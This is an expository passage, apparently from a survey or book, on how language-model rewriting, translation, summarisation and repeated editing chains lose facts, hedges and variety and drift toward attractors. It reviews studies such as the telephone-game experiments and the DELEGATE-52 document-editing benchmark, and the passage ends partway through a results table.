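
Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one text narrows down what the other could be. The inequality holds whenever a pass sees only $V_t$. Geng and colleagues prove a closely related form. If $X$ and $Y$ are two distributions over texts and $P$ is the transition table, then

$$D(XP \,\|\, YP) \le D(X \,\|\, Y)$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easy it is to tell the two distributions apart. If $X$ and $Y$ describe the current versions of two different originals, another pass can leave them equally distinguishable or make them less so, but never more.

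A model can still guess a lost fact, such as the pound sign in the lorry story, from general knowledge and the clues left in the text. But if every trace of the £50,000 figure is gone, the model can't determine that the original contained it. The inequality doesn't apply to a chain that gives the model the original on every pass.

The inequality limits only information about the original, so texts don't have to become more alike. A pass can add variety that has nothing to do with the original. The two-version chain shows this with *entropy*, a measure of variety that is zero when all texts are identical and one bit when two versions are equally common. With the same model and settings, entropy rises from 0 to 0.81 bits if every chain starts at A, but falls from 1 bit to 0.81 if the chains start evenly divided, because the shares move to 25% and 75% in both cases.

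Entropy could never fall if the columns of the table added up to 1 as well as the rows, because no version would then receive more probability than it passed on. A model that prefers some versions to others breaks that condition, so Geng and colleagues conclude that diversity can rise or fall. Llama's padding of the prologue sentence added variety but no information about the original. A greedy chain that swaps two synonyms forever adds no variety and loses no information.

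### What iterated learning predicts

The transition table describes how a chain moves but doesn't explain why some moves are more likely than others. Griffiths and Kalish offer an explanation for chains in which each step is an inference. In their model, each learner hears some sentences, infers which language produced them, and uses that language to speak to the next learner. Learners start with a *prior*, the probability they give each language before hearing anything, and combine it with the sentences they hear to get a *posterior*, the probability they give each language afterward. If every learner picks a language at random according to the posterior, the chain converges to the prior.

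The proof takes three lines. Write $h$ for a hypothesis about the language and $d$ for the data a learner hears, and suppose that the previous learner's hypothesis already follows the prior $P(h)$. The next learner then picks $h'$ with probability

$$\begin{aligned} P_{\text{next}}(h') &= \sum_d P(h' \mid d) \sum_h P(d \mid h)\,P(h) \\ &= \sum_d P(h' \mid d)\,P(d) \\ &= \sum_d P(d \mid h')\,P(h') = P(h') \end{aligned}$$

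The inner sum in the first line is the overall probability of the data, $P(d)$. The third line applies Bayes' rule, and the final step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to 1. So the prior is a stationary distribution, and a chain with a single recurrent class and no strict alternation converges to it from any start. Intuitively, this happens because the learners' prior acts on every step, while the original data enter the chain only once.

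The result depends on learners sampling from the posterior. If they always pick the most probable language, the outcome also depends on how noisy the data are and how much the languages overlap. Suppose that in the Griffiths and Kalish model two languages agree on half of all objects, speakers err 5% of the time, and learners have a 60% prior for the first language. Learners who sample end up speaking the first language 60% of the time, while those who pick the more probable language end up speaking it about 95% of the time. The 95% figure would be the same with a prior of 55% or 90%. If greedy decoding works similarly, a slight preference for one wording could become a near-certainty over a long chain.

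Experiments with people support the theorem for simple tasks. In *Iterated Learning* (Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, 2007), participants in a chain learned a relationship between two quantities, each from the previous participant's answers. The chains drifted towards a few preferred forms, such as a straight upward line, whatever relationship the first participant saw.

Applying the theorem to rewriting takes care because a reviser can copy the full text, which is like hearing data that fit only one language. Griffiths and Kalish show that in that case every language is a fixed point, so the chain never converges to the prior. Polishing is close to this extreme. Open-ended rewriting leaves more for the model to fill in, so its prior should have more influence.

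### Testing the theorem on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried the procedure on GPT-4. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked again in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task at temperature 1, assuming that the model's answers are draws from a posterior.

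The chains settled within 2 rounds for lifespans and 11 for film takings. For everyday quantities, the most common final answers matched those from human chains. One difference was in the reigns of the pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate and GPT-4 estimated more accurately. Zhu and Griffiths also checked whether a prior recovered this way could predict separate answers about cause and effect. Its predictions correlated with those answers slightly better than predictions that assumed no preference, at 0.86 against 0.85 when a cause promoted an effect and 0.79 against 0.72 when it prevented one. However, its average error was slightly worse in the second case. These results modestly support the claim that the procedure had found the model's prior.

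The oddest result came from a coin-flipping task. GPT-4 received the outcome of 10 flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more, and its prediction set the odds for the next 10 flips. Most chains ended near all heads or all tails. If these endpoints reflected GPT-4's prior, that prior would put most of its weight on coins that almost always land on the same side.

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, give a simpler explanation. Suppose the model repeats the proportion it sees, predicting 70 heads in 100 after 7 in 10. Each of the next 10 flips then has a 70% chance of heads, so the total might be 6 or 9 instead of 7. The number of heads keeps changing at random until it reaches 0 or 10, after which it can't change. The average across chains stays at 7, so 70% of the chains that start at 7 heads end at all heads and 30% at all tails. The result looks like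 a prior for biased coins, although the model has no preference.

If this explanation is right, the starting value should affect the final distribution when a model copies the observed proportion, but not when it samples from a posterior. Cui and Yu tested this by running the task from different starting values on six models. GPT-4o-mini behaved as if it were copying, since the share of its chains that ended at all heads closely followed the starting value. Two Claude models ended around 50% heads from every start, and Llama-3.1-70B ended towards the low end. On lifespans, every model reached much the same distribution from every start, as the theorem predicts.

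Reaching the same end point from every start doesn't prove that the end point reflects the model's prior. GPT-4o's coin chains always ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could never get stuck at that end. Cui and Yu don't conclude that GPT-4o believes coins always land heads. They tested only two tasks and did not include the original GPT-4, so Zhu and Griffiths' finding may still hold for the other quantities. In rewriting, too, a chain's end point reflects the procedure as well as the model, so a version that keeps recurring isn't necessarily one the model would choose if asked directly.

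### The telephone game

The most systematic evidence on where text chains go comes from Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They look for *attractors*, texts or kinds of text that chains move towards from different starting points. Their method doesn't assume that models have priors. Six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3, each processed 20 human-written texts for 50 passes, with five repeats. The instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it.

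They tracked four properties. A classifier scored *toxicity*, the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful, from 0 to 1. *Positivity* ran from −1 to 1. *Difficulty* was a readability index based on sentence length and hard words, roughly the years of schooling a reader needs. *Length* was the number of characters. For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

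$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

If the slope $s$ is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly leads to the value $I/(1-s)$, called the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is $1-s$. For example, with an intercept $I$ of 400 characters and a slope of 0.2, the position is 500 characters and the strength is 0.8. A text of 1,500 characters would have 700 after 50 passes and 540 after another 50.

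Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. A further experiment, which varied only how much freedom the instruction gave, confirmed that attraction was stronger when models had more freedom. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its scores quickly dropped to almost zero. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them.

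Results after one pass were often a poor predictor of results after many passes. When the models took inspiration from toxic texts, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after the first pass, but by the ninth pass Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's.

The strength score measures how little the final value depends on the initial one, so a model that ignored its input and wrote about something random each time would score a perfect 1. A straight line also fits badly when texts divide into two groups, as they did by positivity for both Llama models, because the calculated position can then fall where few texts end up. Two texts with the same toxicity and length can have nothing else in common. The results show that chains lose the starting values of these properties, and lose them faster under open-ended instructions, but not that the texts themselves converge.

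### Loops between text and images

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, looked at content more directly. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew a picture from a prompt. A captioning model, LLaVA, described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They ran 100 deliberately varied prompts for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures, making 700 chains. One chain went from a prime minister studying strategy documents for a peace deal to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and finally to a luxurious red room.

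Grouping the 700 final descriptions by similarity produced 12 clusters, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Descriptions changed more from round to round when the captioning model's temperature was higher. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between consecutive descriptions was about 0.13 at low temperatures and 0.22 at high ones, but the same themes appeared at every temperature.

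Hintze and colleagues overstate the similarity of the final images when they call them "nearly identical". Some of the clusters are as broad as "domestic scenes and food" or "landscapes and animals", and the grouping method would have divided the descriptions into clusters however varied they were. It produced 14 to 20 clusters at each single temperature but only 12 in the pooled set, so the exact number means little. The instruction to describe each image "in vivid, artistic terms" may also have shaped the result, because it favours dramatic subjects such as storms and cathedrals over ordinary ones such as car parks. Even so, a peace deal turning into a red room is a large loss, and the picture step makes such losses likely because a peace deal is hard to draw.

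Hintze and colleagues combined four image generators with four captioning models and ran 40 chains for each pair. The captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in step size and the image generator 0.2%. This suggests that drift depends more on what the captioning model mentions than on the image generator, although most of the variation remained unexplained.

Longer runs fit the idea that chains reach texts they rarely leave. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, loops of up to 1,000 rounds became consistent after about 100, but some suddenly switched to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Stopping at 100 rounds would have made the first motif look permanent. Hintze attributes the motifs mainly to training data, in which some subjects are common because people like to photograph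 them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't vary the training data.

### A preference for typical text

Another possible cause is the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In a common form, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward while staying fairly close to its earlier behaviour. The 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* argues that people have a *typicality bias*, preferring familiar text to unfamiliar text of equal quality. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding as a tendency for human raters to favour answers to which an untuned model assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that predicted the raters' choices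 perfectly would therefore pass the bias on to the language model.

A short calculation shows how this narrows a model's output. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before preference training, $q(y)$ its quality, $\alpha$ the strength of the raters' typicality bias and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for straying. If the reward is $q(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y)$, the model that best balances reward against penalty has probabilities

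$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

When two answers are equally good, only the exponent changes their relative probabilities. Two wordings that start with probabilities of 60% and 40% end at 69% and 31% if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, and at 88% and 12% if $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$. This is like lowering the sampling temperature for whole answers at once. In a chain, the same preference acts on every pass, so even a mild preference could add up.

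The wider evidence suggests that preference training is one cause of this, but not the only one. A survey of training methods, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), describes the loss of variety as a common result of training on preferred answers. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after assistant training, which includes more than preference training. The models already had attractors before this training. Assistant training lowered the attractor for length and raised the one for difficulty. It also made the attraction stronger for toxicity, where most people want the same thing, and weaker for difficulty. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the human data they should match, and that further training on examples can correct both too much and too little variety.

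If preference training hides alternatives without removing them, a different prompt should bring them back. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for several answers with their probabilities, then drawing one at random. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Part of the benefit may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that just asks for all the answers to a question. After 50 answers, GPT-4o had covered 90% of the possible answers with the plain prompt and 69% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. After 1,000 answers, the figures were 94% and 92%. These results weaken the case for the verbalized-sampling prompt more than the case for the typicality explanation, because both prompts got the model to produce far more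 than the one answer it usually gives.

### Do different models have the same attractors?

Passing a text between different models could break up their habits if attractors came only from each model's own training, but it would help much less if models share attractors. Rewriting experiments mostly point to separate attractors. In the greedy chains by Geng and colleagues, Qwen and Llama settled on different wordings of the same prologue sentence, and in the telephone game the preferred length depended on the model.

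Evidence for shared attractors comes from single answers to open-ended questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 such questions, taken from real conversations, and collected 50 responses to each question from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to one question had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began descriptions of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Among responses from 25 models, the 50 most similar responses to a question came from about eight different models on average.

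Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with a baseline of responses to unrelated questions, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. They measured pairs of answers that respond to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-question pairs scored above 0.8, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. The overlap is therefore real but much smaller than it first appeared.

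The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the models were impossible to tell apart, 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. If the models had nothing in common, the 50 most similar responses would all come from one model. Eight is between these two figures, somewhat closer to the one for models with nothing in common.

The best evidence for a shared attractor doesn't depend on embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparison in each of 750 metaphors about time from 15 recent models, and 80.5% of the responses used a river. The share was 90.2% in responses from a separate set of 43 older open models. Weaving, which the original study had described as a second main cluster, appeared in only 13.6% of the recent models' responses and 3.3% of the older models'. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried,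 so other topics would probably show less agreement. The river has been a stock image for time since antiquity, so the models may share it because they all learned it from people, but nobody measured how often people choose it.

The model can still produce the less common ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling imagery, or telling the model to avoid what other models would write, lowered the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses. The number of different ideas didn't clearly increase, so the prompts mainly spread responses more evenly over ideas the model was already producing.

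The two bodies of evidence may be compatible. A rephrasing instruction fixes the content and leaves mostly the wording open, and models differ in their wording. An open-ended request leaves the idea open too, and many models tend to produce the same one. If so, switching models partway through a chain would vary the phrasing more than the ideas. Existing comparisons cover either the wording of chains or the ideas in single answers, so testing this would require running the same open-ended chains on several models and comparing the final ideas.

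## How much of the meaning survives?

The news item about the lorry driver's fine kept changing as it was translated into Thai and back. After two round trips, the slabs that fell off the lorry had become one stone slab, and the passing car was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, the fine had gone to a bus, and passing cars had swerved off the road to avoid a large rock. By the 50th, the fine had become compensation and an explosion had been added. By the 100th, the money went to a small car that had collided with the rock.

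The model behind this result was a small one from 2024. Stronger models lose very little when told to pass on everything, but they can still drop most of a text's facts when allowed to choose what matters. Fine detail and expressions of doubt usually disappear before the gist does.

### A hundred round trips

Mohamed and colleagues ran chains like this on 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news stories. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B translated each document into French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese or Thai and back 100 times. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge for FActScore, the share of a version's facts that the original supports.

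The bridge language made a large difference. On the news stories, Llama's score fell at an average rate of 0.004 through French and 0.018 through Thai. Mistral's rates were 0.007 and 0.038, so both models lost facts roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. These rates can't be simple averages per pass, because a loss of 0.018 on each of 100 passes would add up to more than the whole score, so they are useful only for comparison.

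Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training. They also point to the alphabet shared by English, French, German and Dutch. But Vietnamese uses Latin letters too, and with Mistral it lost facts almost four times as fast as French did.

Factual accuracy fell much faster in chains that mixed languages and models. In the hardest setting, each pass took the text through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for every step. By the tenth pass the FActScore was 0.054, meaning the original supported only about one in twenty of the statements in the output. The score then fell only slightly, to 0.04 at pass 100. The drop was faster partly because ten passes in this setting involve 50 translations, compared with 20 in a chain with one bridge language. But chains that used only French and Thai scored almost as low after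 30 translations, at 0.063.

The loss also occurs without translation. Llama, Mistral and Gemma-2-9B were also told to rephrase 30 of the news stories in English while preserving the full meaning. The factual score fell more steadily than in translation and still hadn't levelled off at pass 100. It fell fastest when all three models took part.

Mohamed and colleagues tested two changes that helped, using Llama on 30 news stories. The first was lowering the temperature. Near zero, the factual score of a French translation chain dipped slightly over the first two passes and then held steady, while at temperature 1 it kept falling. A chain that has reached a fixed point can't lose anything more, whereas sampling gives every pass another chance to introduce errors. The second was a stricter prompt with detailed guidelines about preserving the original meaning, which kept more of the facts than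 a bare request to translate.

### Stronger models

A strong model no longer loses much meaning when it translates text through Thai. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) had models translate 200 passages through four languages in a row and back to English, along eight routes. A model judge deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one that altered the meaning and 25 for a critical one, and a passage needed 80 points to pass. On the route through Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Tagalog, 93% of Gemini 3 Flash's passages passed, compared with an average of 97% on three routes made up of languages with plenty of training text.

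The problems now occur in languages with less training text. Gemini's pass rate was 79% on a route that included Hausa and Amharic, and 40% on one that included Quechua and Guarani. Qwen3-30B, a much weaker model, passed 42% of the time on the easy routes and never on the two hardest. This supports the idea that training data explains the earlier problems with Thai. The pass mark is generous, though. If the deductions start from 100, a passage with four major errors still passes, so a 97% pass rate doesn't mean that 97% of the facts survived. Each passage also went through its route only once.

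Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured surviving facts more directly. The texts were short work briefs, each built from twelve invented facts, such as a task's owner, a deadline in days or a port number. Each model in a chain saw only the previous message and had to reissue it in full. After each of six passes, a model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts. This score measures recall, so unlike FActScore it detects omissions.

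Zeng used two models as relays, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a home computer. The briefs travelled in five formats. Ordinary prose was one, and prose with an added instruction to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim was another. The rest were structured: JSON, which here had six fixed fields, subject–predicate–object lines, and lines that each pair a label with a value. On the 50 briefs that both models relayed, recall in four of the formats was:

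| Format | DeepSeek, pass 6 | Qwen, pass 1 | Qwen, pass 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with the added instruction | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| JSON | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Subject–predicate–object lines | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Label–value lines | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

On a larger set of 100 briefs, DeepSeek's recall was at least 0.973 in every format after six passes. Most of the small loss came when the model first converted the brief into the format. Label–value messages, for example, scored about 0.973 after the first pass and stayed there. Ordinary prose was the exception, but it lost only 0.4 percentage points between the first and sixth passes. Giving DeepSeek an extra analysis task on every pass made the messages 24% to 53% longer but left recall almost unchanged.

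Qwen lost facts both when it converted the briefs and in later passes. With ordinary prose, the share of facts it kept fell by 22 points after the first pass. With JSON, it lost a fifth of the facts at the start but only five more points afterwards, perhaps because each fact had a fixed place to go. So format matters a good deal for a weak model but hardly at all for a strong one. However, Zeng compared only one strong model and one weak one, and they differ in many ways besides size. The briefs were also easier to preserve than a working document that each model edits as well as copies.

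### Errors survive too

*Faithful, Not Corrective* also tested whether later passes correct an error. After the third pass, a program replaced the name of a task's owner with a wrong one, changing "Felix Okafor" to "Hassan Petrov", for example. Each chain then continued as two copies, one with the right name and one with the wrong name. Three passes later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. This was about as often as the right name survived in the matching chains, at 86% to 100%.

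Zeng ran this experiment only on the weak model. A strong model that copies nearly everything would presumably copy the error at least as reliably. Neither model could have corrected it, because nothing else in the brief gave the owner's real name. A model might correct a mistake that contradicted another sentence. The wrong name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts.

The error spread further in the lorry story. The bus that had mistakenly appeared by pass 10 was still there at pass 50, but later passes had changed the accident so that the rock hit the bus instead of falling off it.

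### When the model chooses what matters

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used Gemini 3 Flash, which did so well at translation, but got a very different result. Their prompt asked the model to share "the important parts" of a message with the next AI agent. They started with an invented 195-word article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and tracked 26 details through 100 chains of 100 passes each.

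On average, 8.8 of the 26 details (34%) survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 passes, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Asking the model to write up the final message for a human reader recovered essentially none of the lost details, as the data-processing inequality predicts, because the model had only the shortened text to work from.

The city's name, Riverside, survived in every chain. The budget and most of the quantities also lasted well, but dates survived only 35% of the time and the council's 6–3 vote 30%. Percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared fastest, each gone from half the chains within one to three passes. This ranking comes from a single article, so the 100% survival rate for place names is based on one word. It also doesn't separate the kind of detail from its importance to the story. For example, a short version of this article would need the $4.7 million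 budget more than the 11% of residents who were undecided.

The instruction explains most of the gap between these results and Zeng's. Both experiments used recent, capable models, but Zeng's prompt asked the model to keep everything, while this one asked for a selection. Chain length can't account for much of the difference, because most of the hedges and quotations here had gone within six passes, the length of Zeng's chains. Since the prompt asked for omissions, it would be unfair to count every one as a failure. The problem is that the prompt asked for one selection and the chain made a hundred, each from the output of the last. An agent that repeatedly summarises its own history works under much the same instruction.

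### The gist outlasts the detail

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) ran a more practical test of what disappears in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. They had three models with seven or eight billion parameters each rephrase hospital notes, then trained separate programs to make predictions from the rephrased notes. One task was to predict whether the patient would be back in hospital within 30 days, and another was to assign diagnosis codes from a list of about 8,000.

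Over five rounds of rephrasing, readmission prediction stayed stable, but diagnosis coding got progressively worse, sometimes by a large margin. Readmission depends on the patient's overall condition, which many sentences in a note describe, so losing a few does little harm, whereas a diagnosis code may depend on one phrase. This fits the hypothesis that details that appear only once are the easiest to lose.

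Predictions could stay stable even if the notes lost information, because Liu and colleagues trained a new prediction program on each round's notes, and it could adapt to whatever signals remained. When they fact-checked notes after a single pass, they found large gaps. The original notes supported 90% of the statements in Llama's versions, but those versions contained only 59% of the original facts. For notes longer than 2,000 words, Llama's versions contained only 31% of the facts. Accuracy was about 90% in both cases, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the loss.

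Splitting the notes into chunks of about 150 words raised Llama's share of retained facts to 79%, compared with 31% for long notes rephrased whole. Accuracy fell from 90% to 87%, because the model sometimes invented context when the real context was in another chunk. It also made mistakes that a reader might not notice, such as mistaking a blood pressure value for a breathing rate. Liu and colleagues checked the facts on a small sample with one family of model judges, so the exact percentages are less certain than the gap between accuracy and completeness.

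### From "may" to "is"

A paraphrase can keep all of a text's facts and still overstate their certainty. One radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as one of several possible causes of extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how five models paraphrased sentences from radiology reports and sentences stating scientific findings. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each paraphrase or its source sounded more certain, with each pair presented in both orders.

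A single paraphrase changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and 24% to 38% of the radiology ones. When the models rewrote scientific findings as newspaper copy, the highest rate was 75%. Most models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. These rates include slight shifts as well as clear ones. Human raters agreed only weakly with one another about certainty, although the judge matched their average view better than a typical individual rater did.

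Belem and colleagues then ran chains of five passes. In the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came on the first pass. In the radiology sentences, changes accumulated over the passes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain than the original after one pass and 40% after five. The share it had made less certain barely changed. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging words as the scientific ones, so later passes had more left to remove, though Belem and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause.

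Using a stronger model helps much less with preserving certainty than it did with preserving facts in Zeng's study. When paraphrasing radiology sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27%, and the much smaller Haiku changed 29%. GPT-5.4 changed 19%, which was less than the smallest model in its family but more than the middle one. Larger Claude models did do better at rewriting newspaper text, where the rate fell from 75% to 56%. Rates were lower in whole documents, at 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. However, nobody has checked the whole-document version of the measure against human judgments as thoroughly.

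Prompting the model to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the level of certainty cut the error rate for scientific paraphrases from 51% to 40%. The remaining errors raised and lowered certainty about equally often. That removes the average bias, but readers still can't rely on a "may" or "shows" in any one sentence to match the certainty of the original.

Greedy decoding increased certainty changes by 9% to 20%, whereas Mohamed and colleagues found that low temperatures protected facts. These findings can both be true. Greedy decoding avoids the random slips in sampling that damage names and numbers, but if a model's most probable wording is more confident than the source, greedy decoding will pick that wording every time.

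An older study of summaries complicates this explanation. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for claims that had become broader, such as a past-tense result about a study's participants rewritten as a present-tense statement about people in general. Temperature 0 cut the odds of such claims by about three quarters, while asking the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled them. The odds were almost five times as high in summaries by language models as in those by medical experts. The models date from 2023 to early 2025 and varied widely, with the Claude models close to the original abstracts and Llama 3.3 far from them. Temperature had opposite effects in the two studies, perhaps because broad claims aren't quite the same as confident ones.

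Repeated passes can also make a text more cautious. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, from extremely hedged to absolutely certain, and passed each along 100-step chains. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness, and all ended near 4.4. The most assertive versions lost more assertiveness than the most hedged ones gained. If models pull text towards a moderate level, careful medical and scientific writing will mostly become more confident, since it starts below that level. Such a pull can't be the whole explanation, because Belem and colleagues found that two models strengthened about a fifth of the scientific claims that were already confident.

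Outright negation seems to survive better than hedging. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) reports that six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters kept negative sentences negative in almost every translation. These were short sentences translated once, so a "not" in the middle of a long document may be less likely to survive 50 passes.

### Why similarity scores miss a changed number

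Similarity scores average over a whole text, so changing one number has little effect on them. Suppose a rewrite changes a single number in a 200-token text, and that token's best match in the new version has a similarity of 0.6 instead of 1. If nothing else changes, the recall part of BERTScore falls by 0.4/200, or 0.002. A harmless rewrite that replaces ten words with good synonyms, each matching at 0.9, lowers the score more, by 10 × 0.1/200, or 0.005.

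*LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) tested whether automatic measures detect changes in meaning, using 373 small edits to Quebec statutes, such as changing "must" to "may", removing a negation or multiplying an amount by ten. One version of BERTScore gave the altered sentences an average of 0.982, compared with 1 for identical copies and 0.193 for unrelated sentences. The other embedding measures tested were almost as insensitive. A model judge did better, but it still gave the altered sentences 6.69 out of 10 when its prompt listed types of error and told it to deduct one point for each legal error. It penalised them much more heavily under a simpler prompt without the list.

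Scoring programs also often miss wrong names. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, corrupted the reference translations that these programs use as a standard. When the corruption was a swapped name, BERTScore rated a translation higher against the wrong reference than against the right one 95% of the time. Even the best measure tested did so in 23% of cases. The measures mostly scored correctly when the corruption was a reversed negation. They are least reliable on wrong names, a kind of error that tended to last in Zeng's chains.

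The scores can also hide omissions. Ghafouri and Ferrara's library article still had an embedding similarity of about 0.78 to the original after losing two thirds of its tracked details, because the remaining text was on the same topic.

Entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another, are more sensitive than embedding measures. Running them in both directions can reveal additions as well as omissions. In Baral's test, their scores moved 67% of the way from the score for identical sentences to the score for unrelated ones, compared with 2% to 4% for the embedding measures. Some of that advantage may come from training on the same kind of edits. Zeng's method of asking about each fact separately avoids the averaging, but it only catches losses that someone thought to ask about.

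## What happens to a working document after many edits?

A working document usually deteriorates when a language model edits it many times, and most of the damage comes from occasional serious errors. The main evidence comes from DELEGATE-52, a benchmark introduced in April 2026 in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). In the benchmark, 19 models edited real documents 20 times in a row. The documents came from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. By the end, the three best models had lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%.

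Each instruction in these chains calls for one specific change that should leave the rest of the document as it was, unlike a request to paraphrase or polish.

### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

To check an edited document, someone normally has to write out the correct result first. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every edit with a second one that undoes it. In one example, the model is told to split the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into a separate file for each expense category. It is then told to merge the files into a single ledger in date order. If the model does both correctly, the result matches the original, so any difference means that at least one of the edits went wrong.

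Some edits would destroy information that the return pass needs, such as the order of a document's sections. In those cases the instruction has the model record the information in an extra file.

Each document comes with five to ten such pairs. Others for the ledger include converting the amounts to euros and splitting the entries by who received the reimbursement. A chain works through the pairs in random order and starts again when they run out, until it has made ten round trips, or 20 passes. With $V_0$ as the original and $V_k$ as the version after $k$ passes, the score is

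$$\text{score}_k = \text{sim}(V_0, V_k), \qquad k = 2, 4, \ldots, 20$$

where sim is 100% for a perfect match. Every pass is a new session, in which the model sees the instruction and the current files but neither the original nor any earlier version.

The 310 documents contain 2,000 to 5,000 tokens each. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of *distractor* files, which cover related topics but play no part in the edit. For the ledger, these include the organisation's reimbursement policy.

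### Scoring the content

Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each of the 52 fields. The recipe program splits the text into ingredients (40% of the score), steps (40%) and tips (20%). Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing it as 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients has no effect. To check the programs, they deleted parts of each document and required the score to fall at least in proportion, so a document missing a quarter of its parts could score no more than 75%.

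They also tried general-purpose measures on 9,851 of the models' outputs. GPT-5.4, acting as a model judge, agreed most closely with the custom programs, with a rank correlation of 0.63. But some of those outputs were nearly empty, which any method can detect. Among outputs within 20% of the original's length, the correlation fell to 0.47, which accounts for about 22% of the variation (0.47²). Edit distance often penalised harmless changes, while embeddings and model judges gave high scores to damaged documents. BERTScore did worst, at 0.28, but the test was hardly fair because it read only the first 512 tokens of each document.

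This comparison treats the custom programs as correct, but they make mistakes too. For example, a program may fail to read a document that has a trivial formatting error. Laban and colleagues fixed the cases they found and concede that some probably remain. Still, a judge comparing two long ledgers may well overlook one wrong amount, since model judges penalised altered amounts in the Quebec statutes only lightly.

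### Twenty passes, and a hundred

The scores for six of the models show how widely they differed:

| Model | After 2 passes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
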